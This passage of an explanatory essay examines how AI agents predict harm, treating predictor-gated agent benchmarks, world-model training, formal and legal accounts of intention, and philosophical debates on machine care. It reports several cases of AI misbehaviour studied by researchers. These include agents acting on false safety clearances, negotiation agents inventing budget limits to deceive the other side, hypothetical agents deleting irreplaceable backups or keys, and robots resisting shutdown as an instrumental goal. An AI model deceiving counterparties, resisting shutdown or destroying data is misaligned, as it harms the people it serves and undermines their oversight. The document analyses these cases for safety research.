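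In the house, the gate clearly helped only Gemini, which completed 33 per cent of tasks with confirmed safety, up from 20 per cent. GLM's figure fell from 28 to 21 per cent. Some of these differences may be unrelated to predictions. GPT-5.6-Terra's figure fell from 27.5 to 22 per cent when it could ask for advice, but it never asked, so either the offer itself changed its behaviour or the drop was due to chance.

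On digital tasks, agents asked for advice in 25 to 47 per cent of runs and usually changed their next action afterwards. But Zhao and colleagues found that at most 20 per cent of the cases they counted went from unsafe to safe. Advice may also do harm by falsely reassuring the agent. In one transcript, an agent consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report because filing was irreversible. The predictor checked the report for private data, found no violations and gave a risk score of zero. The agent treated this as clearance and filed the report, citing the score. The evaluator then recorded a breach of a rule about access to adjacent cases, which the predictor had missed.

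### Accurate predictors that miss dangers

A predictor can be right about almost all actions and still miss most of the dangerous ones, because most actions are harmless. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 would break a safety rule. Three hypothetical predictors might perform as follows.

| Predictor | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
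| Never warns | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Seldom warns | 20 | 30 | 10 | 96% | 40% |
| Often warns | 45 | 5 | 95 | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 judgements that are correct, and recall is the share of the 50 dangers that the predictor catches. The predictor that warns often is the least accurate but misses only five dangers. But about two thirds of its warnings are false alarms, and a gate that blocked every action it flagged would block 95 harmless ones.

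Zhao and colleagues tested seven predictors on recordings of agents at work. Some missed many dangers despite high accuracy, while some less accurate ones caught more. On household tasks, this problem was worst when predictors had only general safety guidance or rules taken from other tasks.

Recall also tended to fall when the researchers asked about later actions, up to six steps ahead on digital tasks and three in the house. The decline was not perfectly steady, but Qwen3.5-27B's recall on digital tasks was lower at every later step than at the first, whichever rules and method it used. The task is hard partly because the right answer depended on what the recorded agent did next. A predictor might know whose details a report would expose but still fail because it did not expect the agent to publish the report two steps later.

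Other people's choices make prediction harder still. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested models on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and all the orders take effect at once. Qwen3-8B, a small model they had trained on game records, predicted the next board perfectly 65 per cent of the time when given everyone's orders, but only 21 per cent when given only its own. GPT-6-Sol, which they did not train, scored 40.5 and 7.5 per cent. A simple program that treated every order as successful scored 51 per cent with all the orders, so GPT-6-Sol had trouble with the rules as well as trouble predicting opponents' orders.

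Even a perfect reasoner would lose accuracy without the secret orders, so weak reasoning by the models doesn't explain all of the drop. But the errors build up over successive rounds. When Qwen3-8B predicted five rounds in a row from its own earlier predictions, it scored 94 out of 100 for placing individual pieces if it received everyone's orders each round, and 55 if it received only its own orders.

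Ni and colleagues also tested predictions about actions that nobody had taken. They replaced one player's orders and worked out what would have happened with a program that applies the game's rules. When the new orders led to exactly the same board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference 60 per cent of the time, or 29 per cent when it was given the other players' orders.

That improvement suggests Qwen3-8B may have erred partly because it imagined different moves by its opponents for each set of orders, when a fair comparison requires everything else to stay the same. This can't explain GPT-6-Sol's errors, because its rate of false differences rose from 40 to 83 per cent when it was told the other players' orders.

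Errors like these do more damage when an agent uses the predictions to choose its actions. In another test, a player chose from up to ten sets of orders by picking the one whose predicted board looked best. As the number of options grew, the predicted gain rose but the real gain hardly did. Picking the highest prediction favours options whose gains the model overestimates, and a longer list is more likely to contain one. When the model was given everyone's orders, the player's choices were almost as good as those made with the rules program. The player always followed the predictions, so the failure came from errors in them.

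*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) also used predictions in the same way throughout. It tested predictors in artificial systems of 10 or 20 linked variables, with a planner that used no language model and rejected every action whose predicted effects were unsafe. The best predictor learned which variables affected each variable, and a separate mechanism for each. It removed about three quarters of the avoidable violations in the smaller systems and about 60 per cent in the larger ones. Avoidable violations were those committed by a planner that ignored its actions' effects but avoided by one with the true model. The predictor's advantage was clearest when an action set two variables at once, which had never happened in training. But when it had to work out what the variables were, it did worse than predictors with no causal structure.

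### Good forecasts, badly used

Researchers can test whether better predictions would be enough by giving agents perfect ones. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out moves in an exact copy of their environment before making them for real. The tasks were to cross a grid without falling through the ice, find a place in a simulated home, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

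Access to the copy lowered average success for six of the nine models and made no difference to one. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, by one and two percentage points. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in almost every task, and its success fell from 35 to 27 per cent. GPT-5 used it in only 21 per cent of tasks. When the researchers required models to simulate before acting, average success on every task was lower than with no simulator.

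Because the copy was exact, these failures came from how the models used it. They looped, kept making new plans without acting on them, or misread the simulation's results. GPT-4o sorted the failures into these types, so the breakdown is less reliable than the success rates. Qian and colleagues also found that models succeeded less often when they simulated more, but this may be because harder tasks led them to simulate more. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, from 2025. Access to the copy raised its success on the ice grid from 77 to 89 per cent, so at least one model could use a simulator well on one task. Stronger models may be able to do so on more tasks.

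How often an agent changes its plan after seeing a forecast is a poor measure of how well it uses forecasts. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) reports that forecasts changed the planned action of Gemma-4-26B in 5.3 per cent of steps. That would be a good result if the unchanged plans were sound. To measure this, researchers have to alter a forecast and see whether the agent's behaviour changes appropriately.

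Zhao and colleagues did this by corrupting the predictions sent to the gate and the agent. In one version, they replaced the explanation with an irrelevant remark, such as a note that the workspace contained several folders. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM also became safer and completed less, while Gemini got worse on both measures. The researchers conclude that agents can become safer without faithfully using a prediction's content.

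The evidence for this is weaker than it appears because four of the five corruptions damaged the explanation but not the verdict. The gate could still identify the actions the predictor had flagged as risky. The results suggest that much of the extra safety came from the gate's ability to block actions. Qwen apparently needed the explanation mostly to find an acceptable way to finish the task.

The fifth corruption reversed the verdict, so the gate blocked actions the predictor labeled safe and allowed those it labeled risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. This is probably because most actions are harmless, so a reversed gate blocks nearly everything, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. A safety score therefore means little unless the agent also completes its tasks.

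The researchers also carried out each proposed action in an isolated copy of the digital environment and used the real results in place of the predictions. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly raised its completion score, so poor predictions had probably been lowering both. Qwen and GLM became no safer, which suggests a problem in what they do after predicting, or dangers that only appear over several actions.

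Errors in prediction and in the use of predictions can also occur together. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the pour, and the predictor recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor rated the risk at 0.45, on the grounds that careful pouring would manage the hazard. Because that was below the blocking threshold of 0.7, the gate allowed the pour, which failed the safety check.

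### Training agents to predict

Training a model to predict its environment seems to help more than giving it forecasts while it works. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team gave a model the history of a session and an action, such as a terminal command, and rewarded it for predicting what the computer would return. The model used no tools during this training. It then did better as an agent on all seven benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, and from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval, which they used to test the kind of work people give OpenClaw. The prediction training had included no OpenClaw tasks.

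Prediction may have helped in one example, where the model was setting up a mailing list and the mail server kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would determine where to send a message before checking the recipient, and it tried one routing setting after another until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, so it added the address to the list of known recipients and the mail went through.

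The Qwen Team attribute the improvement to this practice of predicting before acting. That is plausible, but they compared the model only with an earlier version of itself, so another form of training might have improved its general reasoning just as much. They also measured whether the agent succeeded, but not whether it avoided harm along the way.

Other teams' results offer some support. When Zhao and colleagues tested the Qwen-AgentWorld model as a predictor, its recall of dangers declined comparatively little at longer range when it judged the later step directly. Ni and colleagues trained a small model to play Diplomacy by copying 1,000 successful games. It met its goal of losing no ground in 47.5 per cent of the games it played. This rose to 55 per cent when they started from a model that had learned to predict the board, and to 59.5 per cent with a better predictor. In *WMLLM* (Li,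 Ran and colleagues, 2026), a model predicted the properties of each molecule it designed before testing it. Its ten best molecules scored slightly higher on average than the best rival method's, 4.26 against 4.18, though the system also differed from its rivals in other ways.

An agent that receives forecasts from outside has to know when to ask for one and how to use it, and the agents that did badly had no special training in either. Training an agent on prediction changes the same weights that produce its actions, which may be why this training carries over better to its actions. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes several other methods that build prediction into an agent's reinforcement learning.

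*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that only 78.3 per cent of the agent's explicit predictions on terminal tasks were correct after training, up from 69.9 per cent before. These figures don't show how many of the errors were failures to foresee damage.

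## Intended effects, foreseen side effects and the system's own intentions

Agents sometimes take an action even though they predict the damage it will do. Suppose the agent that looks after a company's server runs short of disk space and deletes the backups, correctly predicting that the company will then be unable to restore lost data. It may have been trying to destroy the backups or only to free up space. The company loses the same files either way, but the agent's intention, the aim with which it acts, affects what it is likely to do next. If someone gave it a bigger disk, an agent that only needed space would leave the backups alone, but one that wanted to destroy them would still delete them, and would look for another way if someone blocked the command.

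### Reasons and plans

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), explained intention through the reasons a person can give for acting. In her example, a man pumps poisoned water into the tank that supplies a house. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is pumping, that he is filling the tank, and finally that he is poisoning the people inside. Each answer gives a further aim of the same movement. His arm also casts a shadow on the rockery beside him, and he may know this, but it is not part of his reason for pumping.

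In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman treated intentions as commitments that make up a plan. He compared two bomber pilots. One bombs a school to terrorise the enemy, and the other bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill children in the school next door. The first has to work out how to kill the children, must avoid any other plan that would get them evacuated, and will change his target if they move. The second does none of this, though he expects just as many deaths.

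Some early AI programs stored their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) that one could find out what such a program intended by reading its code. A trained network has no explicit record of its intentions. A language model may write out a plan, but what it writes is not always a reliable account of why it acts, as with the OpenClaw agent's confession. A definition of intention for trained systems therefore has to work without a stated aim.

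### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose that an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent.

Suppose the server agent gains 10 points for free disk space and loses 1 point for running the deletion. Its score doesn't depend on whether the company can restore its data. Deleting the backups then scores 9, and doing nothing scores 0.

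If the space were going to become free anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, more than the 9 from deleting the backups. The agent would have no reason to delete anything, so it intends to free the space. Suppose instead that a fault had already corrupted the backups but left the files on the disk. Doing nothing would still be worth 0, and the agent would still delete the files to free the space. The loss of the backups is therefore a foreseen side effect that the agent does not intend.

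This remains true if the agent gives the loss a small negative value. If losing the backups lowers an outcome's value by 3, deleting them is worth 6. Doing nothing when they will be lost anyway is worth −3, so their loss still gives the agent no reason to act.

However, the verdict depends on how the backups would have been lost. If another program were going to remove the files, that would also free the space, and doing nothing would be worth 10. The agent therefore intends to remove the backup files but does not intend to leave the company without backups, even though the first immediately causes the second. Philippa Foot raised a similar problem in 1967 with a party of cavers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the exit. If they blow him up, they can hardly claim that they only meant to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect. The definition gives a clear answer only after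 someone has decided which outcomes to treat as separate.

An agent can also have several reasons, none of which is enough to explain its choice. Suppose that deleting the backups also speeds up a nightly job, which is worth another 8, so that the deletion is worth 17. Guaranteeing the space makes doing nothing worth only 10, and guaranteeing the faster job makes it worth only 8. Guaranteeing both makes it worth 18. Ward and colleagues therefore allow the agent to intend a set of outcomes, Y, if

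E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as under π],

where U is the agent's utility, or how good the result is by its own standards, π is the policy it follows and π′ is an alternative. The set must also contain nothing unnecessary. Without this rule, one could add the loss of the backups to the other two outcomes, and the agent would count as intending that too.

Ward and colleagues' definition amends one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, the older definition says that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted if its action made no difference to that outcome. According to Ward and colleagues, it also requires the outcome to be the best that could happen under the agent's policy. This gives odd results for a system that recommends videos and scores well when people keep watching.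 The system can hold their attention with addictive videos, but it scores best if they fall asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. Under the older definition, it intends people to watch when they fall asleep, but not when addictive videos hold their attention. Ward and colleagues reverse this by fixing outcomes only in the circumstances where the system's choice matters. They prove that under their definition an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

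### A surgeon, a mistaken driver and a coffee robot

Suppose a robot surgeon operates on a patient who has a 10 per cent chance of surviving with surgery and no chance without it, and the patient dies. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, operating had an expected value of 0.1. If survival had been guaranteed without surgery, not operating would have been worth 1, more than operating, so the robot intended to save the patient. If death had been guaranteed without surgery, not operating would still have been worth 0, less than operating, so the robot did not intend the death, even though death was nine times as likely as survival.

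*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the reverse case of an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits his target, he still intended to kill, even though he was likely to miss. Otherwise, a killer could escape a murder charge by choosing a method that would probably fail.

What an agent intends also depends on its beliefs. In a case philosophers have long discussed, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Similarly, if the server agent had mistaken the backups for duplicate log files, it would have run the same commands and done the same damage without intending or foreseeing the company's loss.

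The definition also covers means that an agent doesn't value for their own sake. A robot whose task is to fetch coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stay switched on until it has finished. If any of these steps were guaranteed, the robot would not need to act to bring that step about. So if it resists being switched off, it intends to stay on, even though its only final goal is to fetch coffee. AI safety researchers call such intermediate aims instrumental goals, and worry that a harmless final goal could give a system harmful instrumental goals.

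Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. An earlier formal account of instrumental goals uses the same condition to identify what an agent has an incentive to control. Designers could use it to check whether, for example, avoiding shutdown could help a system score well. But a path means only that an intention is possible, and the absence of a path does not make an outcome safe. The company's ability to restore its data had no path to the server agent's score, so the agent did nothing to protect it.

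### Evidence from behaviour

Because researchers usually can't observe a trained system's beliefs and values directly, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. One example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, although both agents would have seemed to be pursuing the coin on the original levels.

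Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. This is some evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help.

Another of their examples shows that the test can mislead, because guaranteeing an outcome in words can also change what a language model believes or values. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions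 were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

The difficulty is not confined to language models. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits both a goal pursued well and the opposite goal pursued as badly as possible. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with their main definition, but only if the agent makes the best choice after every possible change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions. The test is also very easy to pass, since a thermostat would count as intending to warm the room because it stops heating when the room is already warm. Anyone who thinks intention requires more can ask for the planning that Bratman described.

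Gervais and Nay (2026) report an experiment relevant to that kind of planning in *The Phantom Agent*. They told an agent to build a working web service and, in 50 trials, put obstacles in its way, such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent almost never just repeated a failed command. It tried other methods, sometimes switching to another programming language, and never replaced its goal with an easier one, even when it gave up. This looks more like the planning of Bratman's first pilot than the behavior of a thermostat. But Gervais and Nay did not test whether the agent would stop if a working service already existed. They also report that Claude Code, itself an AI agent, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human steering.

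Cano Córdoba and colleagues look for evidence of intention after an accident. They compare what a system did with everything it could have done. Let P be the probability that the system's policy leads to some event, such as hitting a pedestrian, and let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy would give. The intention quotient is

ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min),

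and the difference P_max − P_min is the scope of agency, or how much the system's choices could matter. A quotient near 1 counts as evidence of intention only if the scope is large enough.

In one test, a simulated car hit a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocked the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18 because even a careful driver could have done little to avoid the collision. The researchers then varied the road surface, the view and the pedestrian's caution. With 20 variations added, the average quotient was 0.86 and the scope was 0.52, which passed their thresholds for evidence that the car intended the collision. Two other driving policies had average quotients of 0.53, which was inconclusive, and 0.14, which counted as evidence against intention.

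A high quotient could mean that a car is trying to hit someone or that it is driving fast and taking no account of pedestrians. The server agent's policy is certain to lose the backups, and doing nothing would certainly have kept them, so the quotient and the scope are both 1, even though the other definition counts the loss as a side effect. Varying how full the disk is would help, because an agent that was aiming to delete the backups would do so even when there was plenty of space. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim that their method provides only incomplete evidence, partly because it does not reveal what the system believed. The method also needs an accurate model of the surroundings and a full description of the system's policy, which investigators would rarely have for a large neural network.

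### What criminal law adds

If courts punished people only for what they aimed at, many would escape blame for harm they knew they would cause. Ashton cites a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, and he would still plant the bomb if they were going to die anyway, so by Ward and colleagues' definition he does not intend their deaths. Ward and colleagues say they are defining only what lawyers call direct intent. English law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects that a person knows are virtually certain, and a murder conviction can rest on it.

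A test of whether deaths were "virtually certain" has to allow for plans that may fail. If the bomb has only a one in ten chance of going off, the deaths are unlikely, but they are certain if the plan works. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of the law in England and Wales, therefore proposed in 1993 to ask what the person knew would happen if he succeeded. Another proposed refinement concerns a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury. It would protect him because his purpose is to save the child from worse.

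The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, ranks four mental elements by how blameworthy they are. The table applies them to a human administrator who deletes a company's only backups.

| Mental element | What it requires | The administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's conscious object | Wants the company to lose its data |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Wants disk space and knows there are no other copies |
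| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Knows there may be no other copies and doesn't check |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of the risk | Never thinks about other copies, though a careful administrator would |

Ashton expects algorithms to cause more harm as a side effect than as an aim. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) therefore adds foreseen side effects to two formal definitions of intention, because a narrow definition can excuse unacceptable outcomes as unintended.

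It should in principle be easier to record what a system foresaw than what a person foresaw, because investigators can inspect a program. But Ashton notes that some systems trained by reinforcement learning choose actions without explicitly predicting their results. Others predict badly, such as the predictors that missed many of the dangers in Zhao and colleagues' tests. If blame depended on what the system foresaw, a company could reduce its share of the blame by using a system that foresees less.

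### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so laws that require a guilty mind might leave nobody liable for harm that a program causes. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who design and use it to a standard of reasonable care. In their view, a company should not owe less care because it has replaced a human agent with a program. If a company's AI agent deleted files and caused a loss, a court would ask whether the loss was foreseeable and whether the developer and the company had taken reasonable precautions, without needing to know why the agent deleted the files.

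The proposal would change how defamation law applies to AI output, for example. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its falsity. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask what a language model knew when it invented a list of crimes and attributed them to a politician. They would treat the model as a possibly defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to prevent such output. A person who asks for the list and then publishes it does have intentions, so ordinary defamation law would still apply to them, and they would have a duty to check the list.

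English courts once applied a similar presumption to people. In 1960 the House of Lords held that a person intends the natural consequences of his actions, whatever he actually foresaw. Ashton reports that the rule was soon reversed because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Ayres and Balkin, however, argue that tests of what a person actually had in mind exist mainly to protect human freedom. People who fear punishment for an honest mistake may avoid saying or doing things that are lawful and valuable, whereas a program has no liberty to protect and no such fear. This argument is convincing for the program but less so for its designers, who could become so cautious that their products refuse harmless requests.

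Gervais and Nay criticise Ayres and Balkin for "metaphysical denial", their term for the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack mental states. They reply that courts have never needed direct access to a mind. Contract law goes by what a person's words and conduct reasonably convey, and courts attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, while keeping responsibility with people.

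Ayres and Balkin also want courts to ascribe intentions to programs, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds, but Gervais and Nay make more use of how a system behaves. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, their agents invented budget limits to get better terms without being told to. The agents would have had no need to invent a limit if the other side were going to believe in it anyway, so the deception was an intended means by Ward and colleagues' definition, even though the principal had never asked for it. Gervais and Nay argue that principals are generally bound by false statements an agent makes within its authority, and that such evidence makes it harder for a company to claim it could not have expected the false statements.

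Serious crimes are harder for either approach. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that prosecutors in the United States and England need a human actor with a guilty mind to convict a company. Ayres and Balkin would apply a standard of reasonable care even where the law requires a human to have acted with purpose or knowledge. That makes it easier to compensate victims, but punishment normally requires more than carelessness. Gervais and Nay look instead at the decision to deploy the system. An executive who knows that an agent pursues its goals in unpredictable ways, and releases it into a hospital without safeguards, may be reckless even without foreseeing the particular harm. An executive who deliberately avoids testing the agent may be treated as having known what the tests would have shown.

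Reasonable care also depends on what people could have foreseen. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, argues that designers cannot foresee everything a system will do if it keeps learning after release, and adds that many American states now ask more generally whether the defendant created or increased the risk. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers should not escape liability just because the harm came about in a novel or obscure way. On that view, if it was foreseeable that an agent told to free space might delete something valuable, the maker of the server agent could not defend itself by saying that nobody had predicted this particular deletion.

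These approaches assign responsibility after the damage. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law themselves. Many laws depend on purpose or knowledge, so such an agent would need some way to apply those ideas to its own plans. It would have to check both what it intends and what side effects it expects, because the server agent could truthfully report that it intended only to get more disk space. It could still miss side effects it had failed to predict.

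## Why an action matters

An agent that foresees a side effect still has to give it the right weight. Suppose the manager of a small clinic asks an agent to free up space on the office laptop. The files include a poster for last year's summer party and a short text file that holds the only copy of the key that decrypts the patient records.

The agent might correctly predict that deleting the text file will leave nobody able to open the records. It might also know that people would call this a disaster, and say so if the manager asked. But it could still delete the file if the seriousness of the loss doesn't influence what it does. People, too, can know that a loss would be serious without being moved by it. A removal man may know that the urn on the mantelpiece holds someone's ashes and that the family would be distraught to lose it, and still throw it into the van like any other item.

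Being moved by the seriousness of an action can mean that the seriousness changes what the agent does, or that the agent cares about it. Sceptics about AI usually say that machines cannot care, and many add that a system that doesn't care will eventually act badly. For practical purposes, the clinic only needs to know whether they are right about the bad behaviour.

### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Topos Institute, 2025). His argument was about language. According to *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University lecture notes, he held that some stories make sense only to someone with a sense of self that guilt, shame or embarrassment can diminish. A translator who doesn't see why an episode was embarrassing will get the German translation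 wrong.

As a prediction about machines, this has held up poorly, because current language models can usually explain what is embarrassing about a story and translate it accordingly. A defender can reply that the models still don't understand the story. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible, and it criticises "additive" theories, which treat care as something added to an understanding that could exist without it. On this view, an agent that doesn't care about the loss of the records hasn't really understood that the loss is serious. That may be the right way to use the word "understood", but it leaves open whether the agent will delete the file.

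By 2006 Haugeland emphasized responsibility. In the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis), he says that someone who didn't give a damn about conflicts between theory and observation couldn't be a scientist, and that people can refuse a rule, while a computer has to execute whichever program has the highest priority. Language models do refuse requests, though one could describe these refusals as obedience to a higher-priority rule. Haugeland considers the same description of people who refuse on grounds of conscience and rejects it as "absurd, and even vile", but calling it that is not much of an argument. The description doesn't fit a trained model very well either, because the model's refusals come from the same billions of adjusted numbers as its other answers, not from a ranked list of rules.

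Brian Cantwell Smith, who took up Haugeland's phrase, distinguishes reckoning from judgement in *Reckoning and Judgment*. He defines reckoning as the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and judgement as dispassionate deliberation "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation. By "dispassionate" he means fair and open-minded, and he thinks this requires caring about the world. A system with judgement knows that when its picture of the world doesn't match the world, the picture is wrong, and it must also care about the difference. Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes Smith as saying of existing systems, "Nothing matters to them".

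Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) reproduces one of Smith's examples, in which a computer copies a file to "the USB stick in slot A". Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another. Smith says the computer fails to notice the swap and has no means of understanding that anything is different, because it cannot distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick the user meant.

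This was fair to the computer Smith describes, but a present-day agent can record the stick's serial number and check it before copying. If someone tells it about the swap afterwards, it can work out that the file is on the wrong stick and try to get it back. A person who missed the swap could do no more. Smith can still say that the agent doesn't care which stick has the file, but then he needs a reason to think that this will affect what it does.

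His warning against using reckoning systems for work that calls for judgement is also hard to apply, because he gives no clear way to identify such work and accepts that people often fall short of judgement themselves. A clinic choosing between an AI agent and a hurried temp would want to know how often each loses something irreplaceable.

### Which facts are relevant

An agent cannot take the key into account unless it notices it among the thousands of other things on the laptop. Researchers encountered a version of this difficulty, known as the frame problem, when they tried to describe actions in formal logic.

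The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the problem using a program with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can conclude that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because its rules leave open whether moving an object also changes its colour. Adding a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged would fix this, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require almost 100,000 rules. Logicians eventually found better ways to express the default that things stay the same unless there is evidence to the contrary, and they consider the technical problem more or less solved.

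Philosophers saw a harder problem behind it, which is how a robot can tell which facts are relevant. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard can assume that the teapot hasn't moved, but it also has to recognize that if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. It could have a rule about which facts are relevant, but relevance depends on the context. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare.

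Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising contexts lead to an infinite regress. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes his example of a program that has to recognise two dots in a picture as eyes. The program must first recognise a face, and to tell facial features from shadows it must know that it is looking at a domestic scene, where faces are likely. It must in turn recognise the domestic scene by its relevant features, and so on. Wheeler adds that shortcuts don't help. A system that has to choose the right shortcut for the situation faces the same problem again, and one that applies the same shortcut everywhere will discard relevant facts as readily as irrelevant ones.

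Dreyfus thought that people escape the regress because they never start from neutral facts. A skilled person enters a situation ready for what normally turns up in it, and things stand out to her because they bear on what she is doing and needs. On this view, what is relevant to her depends on what matters to her. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) concluded that a machine could share our sense of what is significant only if it included a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains.

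Trained networks have weakened this argument, because the regress is a problem for systems that select facts by explicit rules. Haugeland illustrated the relevance problem with the sentence "The box was in the pen." A translator has to recognize that boxes are usually too big to fit in a writing pen, so "pen" must mean an enclosure, unless the previous sentence was about missing microfilm, which could be in a box small enough to hide in a writing pen. Haugeland called the results of a generation of rule-based work on such problems dismal. A modern language model usually interprets the sentence correctly in both contexts. Training has adjusted how much each word in the context affects the interpretation of the others, so the model doesn't look up a rule about relevance.

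Wheeler complained in 2008 that most AI research, including research on networks, had avoided the frame problem by working in small closed worlds. That complaint doesn't apply to the text of the web, but it still applies to many tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) turned the frame problem into a written question and gave it to language models. Whoever writes such a question decides which facts to mention, but nobody has done this for the agent on the clinic's laptop. If the key is in a file called "notes2.txt" and the manager never mentioned the records, the agent has to think of opening the file before deleting it.

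### Having something to lose

Mitchell believes that chatbots can talk about their desires but have none, because they lack a self "for which anything is at stake". This view rests on the idea that an animal must keep feeding and repairing itself or die, so food is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. The clinic's agent does nothing to keep itself in existence, and it is no worse off if the records are lost.

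*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) proposes that artificial agents might come to register that things matter if they were exposed to the risks of having a physical body, and asks on what other basis people could trust them. A piece in Epoché Magazine (2023) expresses a similar hope that models could learn to respect limits such as finitude and time, so that "we might make computers give a damn".

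But a robot that can run out of power has a reason to protect its battery, not patient records. It also has a reason to resist being switched off. The coffee robot in the discussion of intention resisted only because it couldn't fetch coffee while off, but a robot with its own existence at stake would resist even after delivering the coffee. Giving machines something to lose could therefore make them less safe. Defenders of the idea can answer that people learn to care about others partly by being vulnerable themselves. That may be true, but many vulnerable people are indifferent to others, so vulnerability is not enough.

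AI systems can do harm without having ambitions. If an agent deletes the key to free up space, the clinic loses its records even though the agent had no ambitions. Some people have taken comfort in machines' indifference. Mitchell quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden: "The robots won't take over because they couldn't care less." But indifference doesn't prevent harm like the loss of the clinic's records.

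### Acting on reasons

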